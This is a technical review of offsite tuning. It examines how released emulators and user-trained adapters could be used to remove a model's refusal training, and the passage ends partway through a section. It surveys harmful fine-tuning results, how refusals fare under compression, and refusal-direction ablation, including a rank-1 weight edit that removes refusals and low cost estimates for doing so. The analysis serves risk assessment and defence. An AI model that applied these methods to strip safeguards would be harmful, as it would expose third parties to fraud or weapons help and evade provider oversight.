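# Harmful fine-tuning through offsite tuning: released emulators and user-trained adapters

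## How offsite tuning works and where harmful training could enter

Offsite tuning customizes a private AI model without handing the model over. The model's owner (the provider) sends a customer (the user) a compressed copy of most of the model, along with a small trainable piece. The user trains that piece on private data and sends it back, and the provider installs it in the full model. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) introduced the method for cases where neither side will share. For example, a hospital cannot send out patient records, and a provider does not want to give away weights (the model's learned numbers) that cost millions of dollars to train.

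Apart from privacy, the exchange puts at risk the training that makes commercial chat models decline requests for help with fraud or weapons. Either of two steps might undo that training. The provider first puts a weakened but working version of its model on an outside user's computer, and later installs weights trained on data it has never seen.

### Refusal training, harmful fine-tuning and LoRA

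Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word of a text, but not to be helpful or harmless, so developers train it further. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) names the two most common forms of this further training: instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's judgments of its answers. Refusal training is the part that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so more training can weaken or remove them. OpenAI did this deliberately to gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the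 model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusals of such prompts fell close to 0%, and it could keep its scores on ability tests.

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens or removes a model's refusals, on purpose or by accident. In the classic demonstration, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's customization service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, on ten harmful examples. This cost less than 20 cents, and afterward the model followed nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on common harmless datasets also weakened refusals, but less.

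Newer measurements suggest that fine-tuning on ordinary data does little harm, but that training a model to answer harmless questions it is inclined to refuse does considerably more. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small Llama and Qwen models and had another model grade their answers to a set of harmful requests, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Average grades were 4.6 to 4.7 after training on harmful examples and 1.0 to 1.1 after training on ordinary instructions. The researchers then reworded harmless questions to make the model more inclined to refuse them, kept the harmless answers, and got averages of 2.1 to 2.8. Their explanation is that a model trained to answer questions it would have refused can carry the habit over to harmful requests.

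The habit does not always carry over. When Wang and colleagues scattered four alarming keywords through harmless prompts, the trained model answered 69% of the harmful requests without a refusal. When the same keywords were in a block at the end of each prompt, the figure was 5%, presumably because the model learned to ignore the block. This matters for offsite tuning because the method is meant for sensitive data. Hospital notes on overdoses, for instance, have alarming words in no fixed place, and a model might refuse to process some of the notes before training. This is a guess, though, because the experiment used constructed prompts and real records may well give different results.

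Fine-tuning need not touch every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, a size found in GPT-3, a rank of 4 means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, the owner can add BA to W₀ and later subtract it to recover the original. Hu and colleagues used this method to cut the file that stores a customized GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

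Despite this saving, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets in experiments reported in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. Harmful datasets are usually small, so a LoRA update has ample capacity to learn them. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to demonstrate refusals breaking down.

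### The protocol step by step

A large language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. The provider first takes a few layers from the bottom, near the input, and a few from the top, near the output, to form the adapter, which the user will train. The layers in between stay frozen. Xiao and colleagues took two layers from each end of their language models. They had found that this worked much better than tuning the same number of layers at only one end.

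Next the provider compresses the frozen middle to produce the emulator. The standard method drops layers at roughly even intervals but always keeps the first and last. Xiao and colleagues also tried pruning (deleting individual weights) and quantization (storing weights at lower precision), but these left the emulator nearly as good as the full model, so releasing it would give away most of the capability the provider wants to protect.

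Three numbers describe each setup. OPT-6.7B, a language model with 32 layers, becomes "2-18-2", with two adapter layers at each end and the 28 middle layers cut to 18. Under the formula for choosing layers, the provider keeps middle layers 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and so on up to 28, and drops the other ten.

A provider with computing power to spare can then distil the emulator, which means training the surviving layers to imitate the full middle. Let xᵢ be what the bottom adapter layers produce from a piece of pretraining text. The training shrinks the squared distance between the output of the emulator E* and the output of the original middle E, averaged over N such pieces:

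L = (1/N) Σ ‖E*(xᵢ) − E(xᵢ)‖²

Xiao and colleagues did this for language models with fewer than two billion weights. They lacked the hardware to do it for OPT-6.7B, so they used the layer-dropped emulator as it was.

The provider sends out the adapter and emulator, which together form a complete language model that the user can run. Training needs a complete model because it involves feeding in text, measuring errors in the output, and passing an error signal back through the layers. To reach the adapter's bottom layers, the signal has to pass through the middle of the model, which the emulator approximates. Training changes only the adapter's weights.

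When training ends, the user returns the adapter, and the provider creates the "plug-in model" by replacing the original model's first and last layers with it and keeping the full-size middle layers. The adapter can consist of whole layers or of LoRA updates inside those layers. For GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.6 billion weights, LoRA cut the trainable weights from 123 million to 410,000 with no loss in the plug-in model's quality.

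Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success. The plug-in model must beat the untuned full model, or tuning was pointless. It must beat the tuned emulator, or the user could keep the emulator and would not need the full model. And it must come close to the directly fine-tuned full model, so that protecting privacy does not reduce performance too much. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the smaller OPT-1.3B clearly met the first two conditions and came fairly near the third. The plug-in model answered 29.0% correctly, compared with 23.4% for the untuned model, 24.8% for the tuned emulator and 31.4% for the directly fine-tuned model.

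All of these conditions concern the user's own task. *GradOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the method, keeps the same aims and writes them as a formula in which every term is an error on the user's task data. A plug-in model could satisfy the formula even if it had lost its refusals entirely. A test of ordinary fine-tuning by Huang and colleagues suggests that this loss would be easy to miss. They trained a Llama 2 model to classify the sentiment of sentences. As they increased the share of harmful examples in the training data, the model's answers to harmful questions got steadily worse, but its accuracy on the sentences hardly changed.

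### Two routes to harm

One route for harmful training is the emulator, which the user has on their own hardware and which the protocol doesn't require them to delete. Someone who wants harmful answers can train away any refusals the emulator inherited and run it where the provider cannot see, without ever returning an adapter. Most of the people at risk are third parties, such as the targets of a fraud that the model helps to write.

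The potential harm depends on how capable the emulator is. The second success condition deliberately keeps it weak, and the tuned OPT-6.7B emulator did score far below the plug-in model. But the emulator is weak only relative to the full model. An emulator a third the size of GPT-3 would have nearly 60 billion weights, and Xiao and colleagues concede that emulators for models of that class remain huge. Kim, Kim and Bak (2023) also criticize the emulator's size in *PEMA*, which presents a rival method. They are concerned about cost, but a big emulator would also be more useful to someone who stole it.

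Accidental harm from the emulator seems a smaller worry. It would require a user to run the tuned emulator locally, perhaps to save on fees, without knowing that the tuning had weakened its refusals. The user's own staff or customers would then get the harmful answers. Most honest users have little reason to run the emulator this way, since it is meant to perform worse than the full model.

The other route is the returned adapter, and here any harmful answers come from the full model. A malicious user trains the adapter on harmful examples, with the emulator standing in for the middle layers, and sends it back. If the adapter still produces compliance with harmful requests when plugged into the full model, the provider has compromised its own model by installing it. Letting only the submitting user query the plug-in model does little to protect others, because that user is the one who wants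 the answers. Huang and colleagues also describe a risk to the provider, in which a user deliberately corrupts a hosted model and draws harmful answers from it, leaving the provider liable because the answers came from its server.

They consider accidental harm the more common case, and the person harmed may then be the user. Xiao and colleagues suggest a personal assistant as one application. If someone tuned an assistant on their own messages for their use alone, and the tuning happened to weaken its refusals, it could expose them to, say, instructions for self-harm. If the user offers the plug-in model to others, those people could be harmed too. Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot for high school students whose maker trusts the original model's safety training and does not notice that customization has damaged it.

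The provider's other customers should be safe as long as the provider keeps the adapters separate. This is practical with LoRA because, according to Thinking Machines, one server can hold many adapters in memory and run them side by side over the same unchanged weights.

### What the provider can still check

The natural comparison is hosted fine-tuning, in which the user uploads data and the provider does the training. Microsoft screens uploaded data before training on its Azure service, rejects jobs with harmful content, and then tests the finished model in simulated conversations before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a similar test in 13 categories, with a block on any model that fails too often in one of them. (OpenAI is now winding the service down and has closed it to new users, according to OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide.)

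| Point of control | Hosted fine-tuning | Offsite tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider receives the data and can screen it | Data stays with the user |
| Training run | Provider chooses the method and settings | User chooses them, on the user's own machine |
| Finished weights | Provider holds them and can test the model before release | Provider receives the adapter, and can inspect it and test the plug-in model before release |
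| Outputs in use | Provider can filter and monitor them | Provider can filter and monitor the plug-in model's outputs, but not the emulator's |

Offsite tuning gives up the first two by design. The method exists to keep the data with its owner, so training has to happen there too.

The loss of data screening is a real weakness of offsite tuning, but it is easy to overrate because harmful training data can pass a screen. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten examples, which had no openly toxic content but were meant to make obedience the model's first priority. Afterward, the model was willing to fulfill almost any harmful instruction. Wang and colleagues ran a content filter over their reworded questions, and it flagged none of them. Openly harmful data still did much more damage in their tests than the reworded questions did. With a screen, an attacker at least has to find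 data that will pass it, while in offsite tuning the attacker can use openly harmful data.

Control of the training run may matter as much. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI let them change only the number of passes over the data. Huang and colleagues recommend that providers use a low learning rate (the size of each training step), partly because it keeps harmfulness from rising much. An offsite user can set the rate as high as they like. They can also use a different training objective, or none at all, because the provider receives only a file of numbers, with no proof of how the user made them.

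So an offsite provider has to rely on examining the adapter, testing the plug-in model and watching its outputs. Xiao and colleagues do not address this problem. They list as limitations the emulator's size, the cost of distillation, the lack of a theory, and the risk that someone might reconstruct the full model or the user's data from the emulator and adapter, but not misuse. Their experiments could not have shown a loss of refusals, because the language models they tested (GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM) had no refusal training. Two years later, Yao and colleagues still used OPT and the original LLaMA models, and their limitations do not mention misuse either. No published experiment seems to have taken a refusal-trained model through the whole exchange and counted its refusals at the end.

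## What the method's design implies about harmful adapters

Without a direct experiment, we can best predict what a harmful adapter would do in the full model by reasoning about the method's design. The user trains the adapter with gradients computed on the emulator, but the provider installs it in the full model. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows which way to change each weight to reduce the model's error. Xiao and colleagues describe the emulator's gradients as approximate, and a little calculus shows how good the approximation has to be.

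### When training on the emulator carries over

Call the adapter's weights a. Let L_E(a) be the error on some dataset with the adapter in the emulator, and L_F(a) the error on the same dataset with the adapter in the full model. One training step of size η on the emulator moves the adapter by

Δa = −η ∇L_E(a)

and, if the step is small, changes the full model's error by roughly

ΔL_F ≈ ∇L_F(a) · Δa = −η ∇L_F(a) · ∇L_E(a)

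The full model's error therefore falls whenever the dot product of the two gradients is positive, meaning they point less than 90 degrees apart.

Suppose the adapter had only two weights, with a gradient of (2, 1) in the full model and (1, 2) in the emulator, about 37 degrees apart. A step of size 0.1 on the emulator moves the adapter by (−0.1, −0.2), which changes the full model's error by 2 × (−0.1) + 1 × (−0.2) = −0.4. The same step on the full model would change it by −0.5, so even this rather poor emulator achieves 80% of the reduction. An emulator gradient of (1, −2) would leave the full model's error unchanged, and (−2, 1) would raise it by 0.3.

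The condition doesn't depend on the subject of the dataset. A falling error means better notes if the data are medical notes, and more compliance if they are harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers picked out harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful data. Fine-tuning on these examples weakened safety, as one would expect if the direction of the update matters more than the topic.

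The condition covers only one small step, while real training takes many steps and the gradients change along the way. It also has to hold separately for each dataset. An emulator could be 37 degrees off for medical notes and 90 degrees off for harmful answers. Honest customization would then work, but the attack would fail. For these two reasons, the condition doesn't prove that harm carries over, but it does remove any general reason to expect that harm won't.

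### Compression may have erased the refusals

Harmful training teaches an adapter to overcome refusals only if the emulator refuses harmful requests. If compression has destroyed the refusal behavior, the emulator gives little error signal about refusing, and the adapter mostly learns the content and style of the harmful answers.

A weak signal by itself gives little protection. In the example above, shrinking the emulator's gradient to (0.1, 0.2) cuts the improvement from 0.4 to 0.04, but a user can compensate by taking steps ten times as large. AdamW, the training algorithm that Xiao and colleagues used, makes a similar adjustment automatically by dividing each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The attack fails only if the remaining signal points in a direction unrelated to refusing.

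Refusals often survive compression, at least in part. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned half the weights of two Llama chat models. Llama 2 failed to refuse 16 of 100 harmful prompts before pruning, 17 after pruning with a method that considers how strongly each weight's inputs respond to ordinary instructions, and 60 after pruning with a cruder method that deletes the smallest weights. In every compressed model they examined, a single direction in the internal activations still controlled refusal. Removing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

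Other results give less reason to expect the emulator to keep its refusals. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that removing certain weights, as few as 3% of the total, can compromise a model's safety. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that safety behavior in a model that handles both images and text changes sharply between 30% and 50% pruning. It also separates harmful compliance from incoherent output. This distinction matters here because a badly damaged emulator may stop refusing only because it can no longer write sensible answers.

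These experiments pruned individual weights or lowered their precision. The standard emulator instead omits whole layers. Xiao and colleagues cut the 20 middle layers of OPT-1.3B to eight. Removing that many layers could well do more damage to refusals, though distillation might restore some of that behavior.

If compression does erase refusals, the emulator is a less promising place to train a refusal-removing adapter, but the provider has released a model without its safeguards. A provider could instead choose a compression method that better preserves refusals. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning* describes one that protects the parts of the model involved in refusing and gives refusal rates up to 50% higher than ordinary pruning with the same amount of compute. This would make the emulator safer for honest users, but it would also give malicious users a more accurate target to train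 against.

### Refusals may depend on the frozen middle

The other reason for doubt is that the user never changes the full model's middle layers. If the model's refusals depend on those layers, it might keep refusing no matter how the user trains the layers at the two ends.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tried to locate refusals by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They tested the hybrids on 100 harmful prompts that the first model refused and the second answered. Copying the first five layers restored 8 refusals, as did copying the last five. Copying only each layer's MLP weights (the part that processes each word's representation separately) restored 61. In another test, they added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, one block at a time, always choosing the block that restored the most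 refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, across two pairs of models with 28 and 32 layers.

This supports the idea that an adapter with two layers at each end holds very little of the refusal behavior. But the middle five layers alone also restored only 8 refusals, so the behavior seems to depend on many layers together. Zong and colleagues also tested how to add refusals, which may be much harder than breaking them. The adapter's bottom layers shape everything the middle layers receive, so they might learn to disguise a harmful request. Its top layers come after the middle and might learn to override the decision to refuse. In the vision-language model, that decision had largely formed by layer 27, so the last layers would have a fairly clear signal to override.

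However, the adapter learned its override from the emulator's signal, and the override has to match the full model's signal. Chhabra and Khalili found that pruning often shifted the layer where the refusal direction was easiest to find, for instance from layer 14 to layer 12 in Llama 2, while quantization left it unchanged. An adapter trained against a shifted signal might partly miss the full model's. This seems the stronger of the two reasons for doubt, but it applies only to designs that withhold the middle layers from the user, which several newer designs don't do.

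### What newer emulators change

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleOT*, start from the observation that some layers matter more than others, so dropping them at even intervals is wasteful. Their method gives each layer i an importance score sᵢ. In each round it builds three candidate models, replacing half the layers in each with small trained networks called harmonizers. Candidate j then earns a reward of

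rⱼ = e^(−Lⱼ) − (1/3) Σₜ e^(−Lₜ)

where Lⱼ is the candidate's error on held-out text. The reward is positive if the candidate does better than the average of the three. Each layer that the candidate kept then gets a new score,

sᵢ ← sᵢ + rⱼ σ(sᵢ)(1 − σ(sᵢ))

where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, so that scores far from zero change more slowly. The most important layer in each quarter of the model becomes part of the adapter. By default, harmonizers replace a quarter of all the layers. The emulator keeps the others but stores their attention matrices (which combine information from different words) as low-rank approximations, which lose detail.

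The main change to the adapter route is that the user now trains layers at four depths, perhaps including one in the region that Zong and colleagues identified. This weakens the frozen-middle argument. The erased-refusal argument may become stronger, because the scores measure only how well a model predicts ordinary text. A layer that matters mainly for refusing would get a low score, so a harmonizer might replace it.

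GradOT, the 2025 method from Yao and colleagues, works on gradients directly. It treats compression as adding noise δ to a weight matrix and looks for the compression with the lowest score:

score(δ) = ‖Hδ‖₁ − λ g · δ

g is the gradient of the error for that matrix, and H contains the error's second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes with the weights. The first term estimates how far the compression would shift the gradients. The second term subtracts the expected rise in error, so the search favors compressions that make the emulator worse. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The method applies low-rank approximation to attention and deletes channels from the MLPs, while the adapter remains two layers at each end.

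GradOT is designed to satisfy the gradient condition while leaving the user with a poor model. It largely succeeds on question answering, as these average scores on eight benchmarks show. All scores are for OPT-1.3B, which averages 42.5 untuned and 49.9 after direct fine-tuning.

| Method | Emulator before tuning | Emulator after tuning | Plug-in model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without distillation | 28.2 | 43.2 | 46.5 |
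| Original, with distillation | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| ScaleOT, without low-rank step | 41.2 | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| ScaleOT | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.9 |
| GradOT | 27.3 | 45.0 | 49.8 |

The gap persisted on the larger LLaMA-7B, where both newer methods reached 58.2 and the original method without distillation reached 54.1. Yao and colleagues plotted the error around GradOT's solution and found that the solution lay in the same basin as the one from direct fine-tuning, which suggests that the gradients stayed useful well beyond the first step.

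The middle columns are relevant to the emulator route. GradOT's emulator looks close to useless when the user receives it, but tuning raises its score from 27.3 to 45.0, above that of the untuned full model. An attacker would also tune the emulator before using it, so its score before tuning is a poor guide to the danger. However, the scores come mostly from short multiple-choice questions, and an emulator that can learn to pick answers may still be unable to write working instructions.

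GradOT's gradient matching also depends on the data used to compute its score. Yao and colleagues used 1,500 question-answering examples, and the method worked noticeably less well when they used general text instead. Gradients for harmful requests might match less closely for the same reason. A provider could try to widen that difference by searching for a compression that preserves gradients on ordinary tasks but distorts them on harmful ones. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a malicious user might still find harmful examples that the provider had not included in the search.

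### Training on a pruned model and restoring the adapter

*Train Small, Infer Large* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes LoRAM, a method for saving memory that transfers adapters between models differently. LoRAM prunes the full model and trains a LoRA update on what remains. It then restores the update to its full size by filling in zeros where weights were pruned, and adds the result to the full model. Before training, the model's publisher can briefly retrain the pruned model on about 105 million tokens (word pieces) of general text to bring it closer to the original.

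This raised LLaMA-2-70B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52% to 57%, with storage for the weights cut by a factor of almost 13. A LLaMA-2-13B model trained directly with LoRA scored 37%. The training data were general instructions and answers, so part of what transferred from the small model to the large one was a broad way of responding, which is closer to refusing or complying than skill at a single benchmark would be.

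A provider could release only the pruned model and accept LoRA updates in return, although the method isn't intended for privacy and users may have the full model too. Those updates would change the attention and MLP weights of every layer, so the argument based on frozen middle layers would no longer apply. However, the provider would add back the weights removed by pruning, unchanged, which might restore some refusals.

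LoRAM also shows how differently the two routes can perform. At the most extreme setting, which cut storage by a factor of more than 28, plain pruning gave a perplexity of 622 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The full model with an adapter trained at that setting stayed near 2.5. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *EMLoC*, found a similar gap with a vision-language model. After tuning, their smallest emulator answered 6.3% of questions about scanned documents correctly, while the full model with the same adapter answered 92.3%. Most of that is presumably the full model's own ability. Their 38-billion-weight model gives clearer evidence that something useful carried over, because its score on medical images rose from 52.5% to 57.0% with an adapter trained on a five-billion-weight emulator. So a provider can't assume that an emulator too weak to misuse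 will produce harmless adapters.

EMLoC adds a step that corrects the returned update so that, for the inputs the update responds to, each full-size matrix gives nearly the same output as the compressed matrix did during training. If compression had weakened refusals on those inputs, the correction might copy that weakness into the full model.

All of these results concern ordinary ability. ScaleOT's tests, like GradOT's, used base models without refusal training. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closest to an exception in *FedProxy*. They ran the original method and two variants on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, but scored only task accuracy. Lin and colleagues likewise ran offsite tuning on an instruction-following vision-language model and measured only accuracy. FedProxy's own method lets the user change the model's middle layers more than ScaleOT does.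 The user trains every layer of the compressed model, and the provider overwrites the matching layers of the original with the trained ones.

### Does a small adapter limit harm?

Results on ordinary tasks give little support for the idea that a provider could reduce the danger by accepting only very small adapters. Xiao and colleagues' 410,000-weight LoRA adapter for GPT-2 XL gave a plug-in perplexity of 14.84, against 14.94 for the full 123-million-weight adapter. ScaleOT without its low-rank step shows the same pattern, at 14.53 and 14.60. Perplexity was worse, at 18.75, with BitFit, which trains only the model's 83,000 bias terms (constants added to each layer's outputs), but that may be due more to which weights it trains than to how many.

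Removing refusals may need even less room than learning a task. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, then a weight matrix W stops writing along it when the owner replaces W with

W − r(rᵀW)

This edit is a rank-1 LoRA update with B = −r and A = rᵀW. It takes 8,192 numbers for a square matrix 4,096 wide, the width of Llama 2 7B, so an adapter of 410,000 weights has room for 50 such edits. Editing both matrices that write to the main stream of activations in all 32 layers would take about 750,000 numbers, in a model of nearly seven billion. Some researchers think refusal involves several directions, not one. That would multiply these figures, but they would still be small.

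An adapter's position constrains it more than its size does. Chhabra and Khalili removed the refusal direction at every layer, which an adapter confined to the two ends of the model can't do, however large it is. It would have to break refusals some other way, and nobody knows how much capacity that takes. Size could also start to matter if developers made refusals less fragile. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) removed the neurons most important to safety during training, so that the model had to relearn its refusals using other parts. This made four models much more robust to attacks that prune weights, but it is not known whether it also helps against small harmful adapters.

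### The cost of a faithful emulator

Better customization usually requires an emulator that behaves more like the full model. When Xiao and colleagues distilled the OPT-1.3B emulator, the plug-in model's perplexity improved from 14.63 to 13.15, and the tuned emulator's improved from 18.44 to 15.54. *FedBiOT* (2024) describes a multi-user version in which the provider keeps retraining the emulator during customization, so that its outputs stay close to the full model's as the adapter changes.

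Each such improvement probably increases the risk from both routes to harm. A more faithful emulator is a better model for someone to strip of refusals and run privately, and its gradients are a better guide to what will work in the full model. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that an emulator's poor performance may lower the risk of users turning it to other tasks. ScaleOT's low-rank step and GradOT's scoring rule weaken the emulator while keeping its gradients useful. This reduces the risk from the emulator route but does little to reduce the risk from the adapter route, because training a harmful adapter also depends on useful gradients.

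## Experiments on removing safeguards from small and compressed models

A user who wants harmful answers from the emulator has no reason to follow the protocol. They hold all of the emulator's weights, so they can train its middle layers as well as the adapter. No one seems to have published an experiment that does this to an emulator made from a refusal-trained model, but researchers have good measurements of what emulators can do and have tested refusals in many other models after shrinking or retraining them.

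### What an emulator can do

Xiao and colleagues tuned their emulators on the same tasks they used to test them. For OPT-6.7B, two of the tests give very different impressions. PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work, so guessing scores 50%. WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N words before seeing it. A perplexity of 13 means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 13 equally likely words.

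| Model and type of emulator | PIQA, untuned full model | PIQA, tuned emulator | WikiText perplexity, untuned full model | WikiText perplexity, tuned emulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, distilled | 70.9% | 70.3% | 20.44 | 17.64 |
| OPT-1.3B, distilled | 71.6% | 71.6% | 31.48 | 15.54 |
| OPT-6.7B, layers dropped only | 76.2% | 59.4% | 24.24 | 13.48 |
| BLOOM-7.1B, layers dropped only | 72.7% | 66.4% | 15.34 | 22.40 |

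The tuned OPT-6.7B emulator did only a little better than guessing on PIQA, yet it predicted WikiText far better than the untuned full model did. The WikiText comparison favors the emulator because the full model had not been tuned on these articles, whose oddly spaced punctuation a model can learn quickly. With the user's adapter installed, the full model reached a perplexity of 10.78 on WikiText.

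Even so, the result shows how a model can be weak in general but strong on one task it was trained for. Predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article depends a lot on vocabulary, phrasing and layout, which a damaged model can learn from examples. PIQA requires knowledge of how objects behave. The emulator presumably lost that knowledge along with the missing layers, and a modest set of training questions can't replace it. The pattern didn't hold for BLOOM, whose tuned emulator was still worse at WikiText than the untuned full model.

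The danger of a weak emulator depends on the kind of misuse. It might be enough for a scammer who wants thousands of messages in the style of a bank, but it would probably be little use to someone who wants help with a weapon, because that takes a model that can reason about unfamiliar problems. This is an extrapolation from perplexity, which doesn't measure whether a message would fool anyone.

Retraining a compressed model can restore some abilities more fully than others. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. When Llama-3.2-1B lost two of its 16 layers, it could no longer write any correct commands for software tools, and its score on school mathematics fell to 7% of the original. Retraining on a million tokens brought tool use back to 88% of its original score, but mathematics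 only to 38%. With about 4.5 times as much training, mathematics reached 58%.

Many of these runs fit on a laptop graphics card, so cost would not deter anyone from trying the same on an emulator. Their results might be weaker, though, because Dhoka and colleagues had the unpruned model write the training answers and chose training data that closely resembled the tests.

Newer emulators are considerably stronger. Yao and colleagues report 73.6% on PIQA for a tuned emulator of OPT-6.7B. Its average over eight question-answering benchmarks was 50.2, against 48.4 for the untuned full model. For LLaMA-7B, the averages were 52.1 and 49.8. These averages slightly overstate the emulators' performance because of one benchmark, WebQuestions, on which the untuned LLaMA-7B scored zero and the tuned emulator scored 29.6. The untuned model probably scored zero because its answers weren't in the form the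 test expected. Without that benchmark, the full LLaMA-7B leads by 56.9 to 55.3, and the two versions of OPT-6.7B are practically level. A provider should therefore expect a tuned modern emulator to come close to the untuned original on the task it was tuned for.

### Do refusals survive compression?

Of the available experiments, the one by Dhoka and colleagues comes closest to measuring refusals in an emulator, because it removed whole layers. The four models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterward.

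A real emulator might lose more than this. Dhoka and colleagues removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers, choosing those that changed their input least. The emulator for OPT-6.7B drops nearly a third of the model's layers and the one for OPT-1.3B drops half, both at even intervals regardless of what each layer does. When Dhoka and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3.2-1B's layers, five of the six abilities they tracked fell to chance level.

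Some of the answers that replaced refusals may have been nonsense rather than harmful help. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if its opening contained one of 27 typical phrases, and they did not check whether the other answers were harmful. This method agreed with a human reader on 92% of a sample, so the fall in refusals is real, but the rise in harmful answers is probably smaller than that fall.

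The effect of retraining depended on the data. The original Qwen model was very cautious, refusing 97% of the unsafe prompts and 51% of 100 harmless ones. Retraining on a mix that included refusals largely restored this caution. When the refusal examples were left out, the retrained model refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and only 6% of the harmless ones. Distillation in offsite tuning uses ordinary pretraining text, which contains few refusals, so it may restore an emulator's abilities more than its caution. However, distillation also copies the internal outputs of the middle layers, which may carry some information about refusing that written answers don't. A provider that wanted a more cautious emulator could add harmful requests to the distillation text and test whether this helps.

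Results for other kinds of compression are mixed. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Llama 2 7B accepted 35% of the prompts it should have refused after ordinary pruning at a 30% setting, compared with 22% under the method that protects safety-related parts. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that refusals in small models broke down after pruning of only 10% to 20%. It also gives an example of a model that wrote a previously refused attack after its weights were stored in 4 bits. Yet in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, 4-bit storage preserved refusals better than pruning did, and only 1.9% of the outputs were incoherent.

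Because these results vary so much, a provider can't tell from the compression method whether an emulator will refuse harmful requests. The emulator's general quality is also a poor guide. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), a paper on quantizing finished models, cites an earlier finding that quantization can erase safety training while perplexity stays low. The only reliable check is to send harmful requests to the finished emulator.

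### Copying a model from its answers

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) reports more alarming numbers from a study of imitation, but they are less relevant to emulators. Jahan and Sun sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, then trained an imitator on 25,000 of the answers for about $12. Meditron failed to refuse 14% of 50 harmful medical prompts, while the imitator failed to refuse 94%.

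Jahan and Sun built the imitator from Llama 3 8B, a different model that shared none of Meditron's safety training, instead of compressing Meditron. They trained it only on harmless questions and answers. Before this training, Llama 3 failed to refuse 78% of the harmful prompts. Imitation therefore accounts for failures on eight of the 50 prompts, and most of the gap between teacher and imitator existed beforehand. An emulator, by contrast, starts with the provider's own weights, so it inherits whatever refusal behavior the remaining layers can still produce.

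The measurements also have problems. A safety classifier labeled 66% of Meditron's answers unsafe, which is hard to reconcile with a model that supposedly refused 86% of the prompts. And on one standard measure of similarity in meaning, the untuned Llama 3's answers to ordinary medical questions were closer to Meditron's than the imitator's were, so it is doubtful that the imitator acquired much medical skill. The finding that does apply to emulators is fairly modest. Training on a model's harmless answers doesn't pass on its refusals, which agrees with what Dhoka and colleagues saw when they left refusals out of the retraining data.

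### Training away the remaining refusals

Someone who holds an emulator can probably remove any refusals it keeps. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. With one graphics processor and less than $200, they fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 70B, then the most capable model with downloadable weights. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful prompts, and the fine-tuned version refused five. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 62% to 63%. They trained on top of weights compressed to 8 bits, so that form of compression did not prevent the attack.

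Later work covers a much wider range of sizes. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removed safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. One of their methods was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with helpful answers. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with as many as 95%. To estimate how much a model could help an attacker, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied two numbers:

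effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

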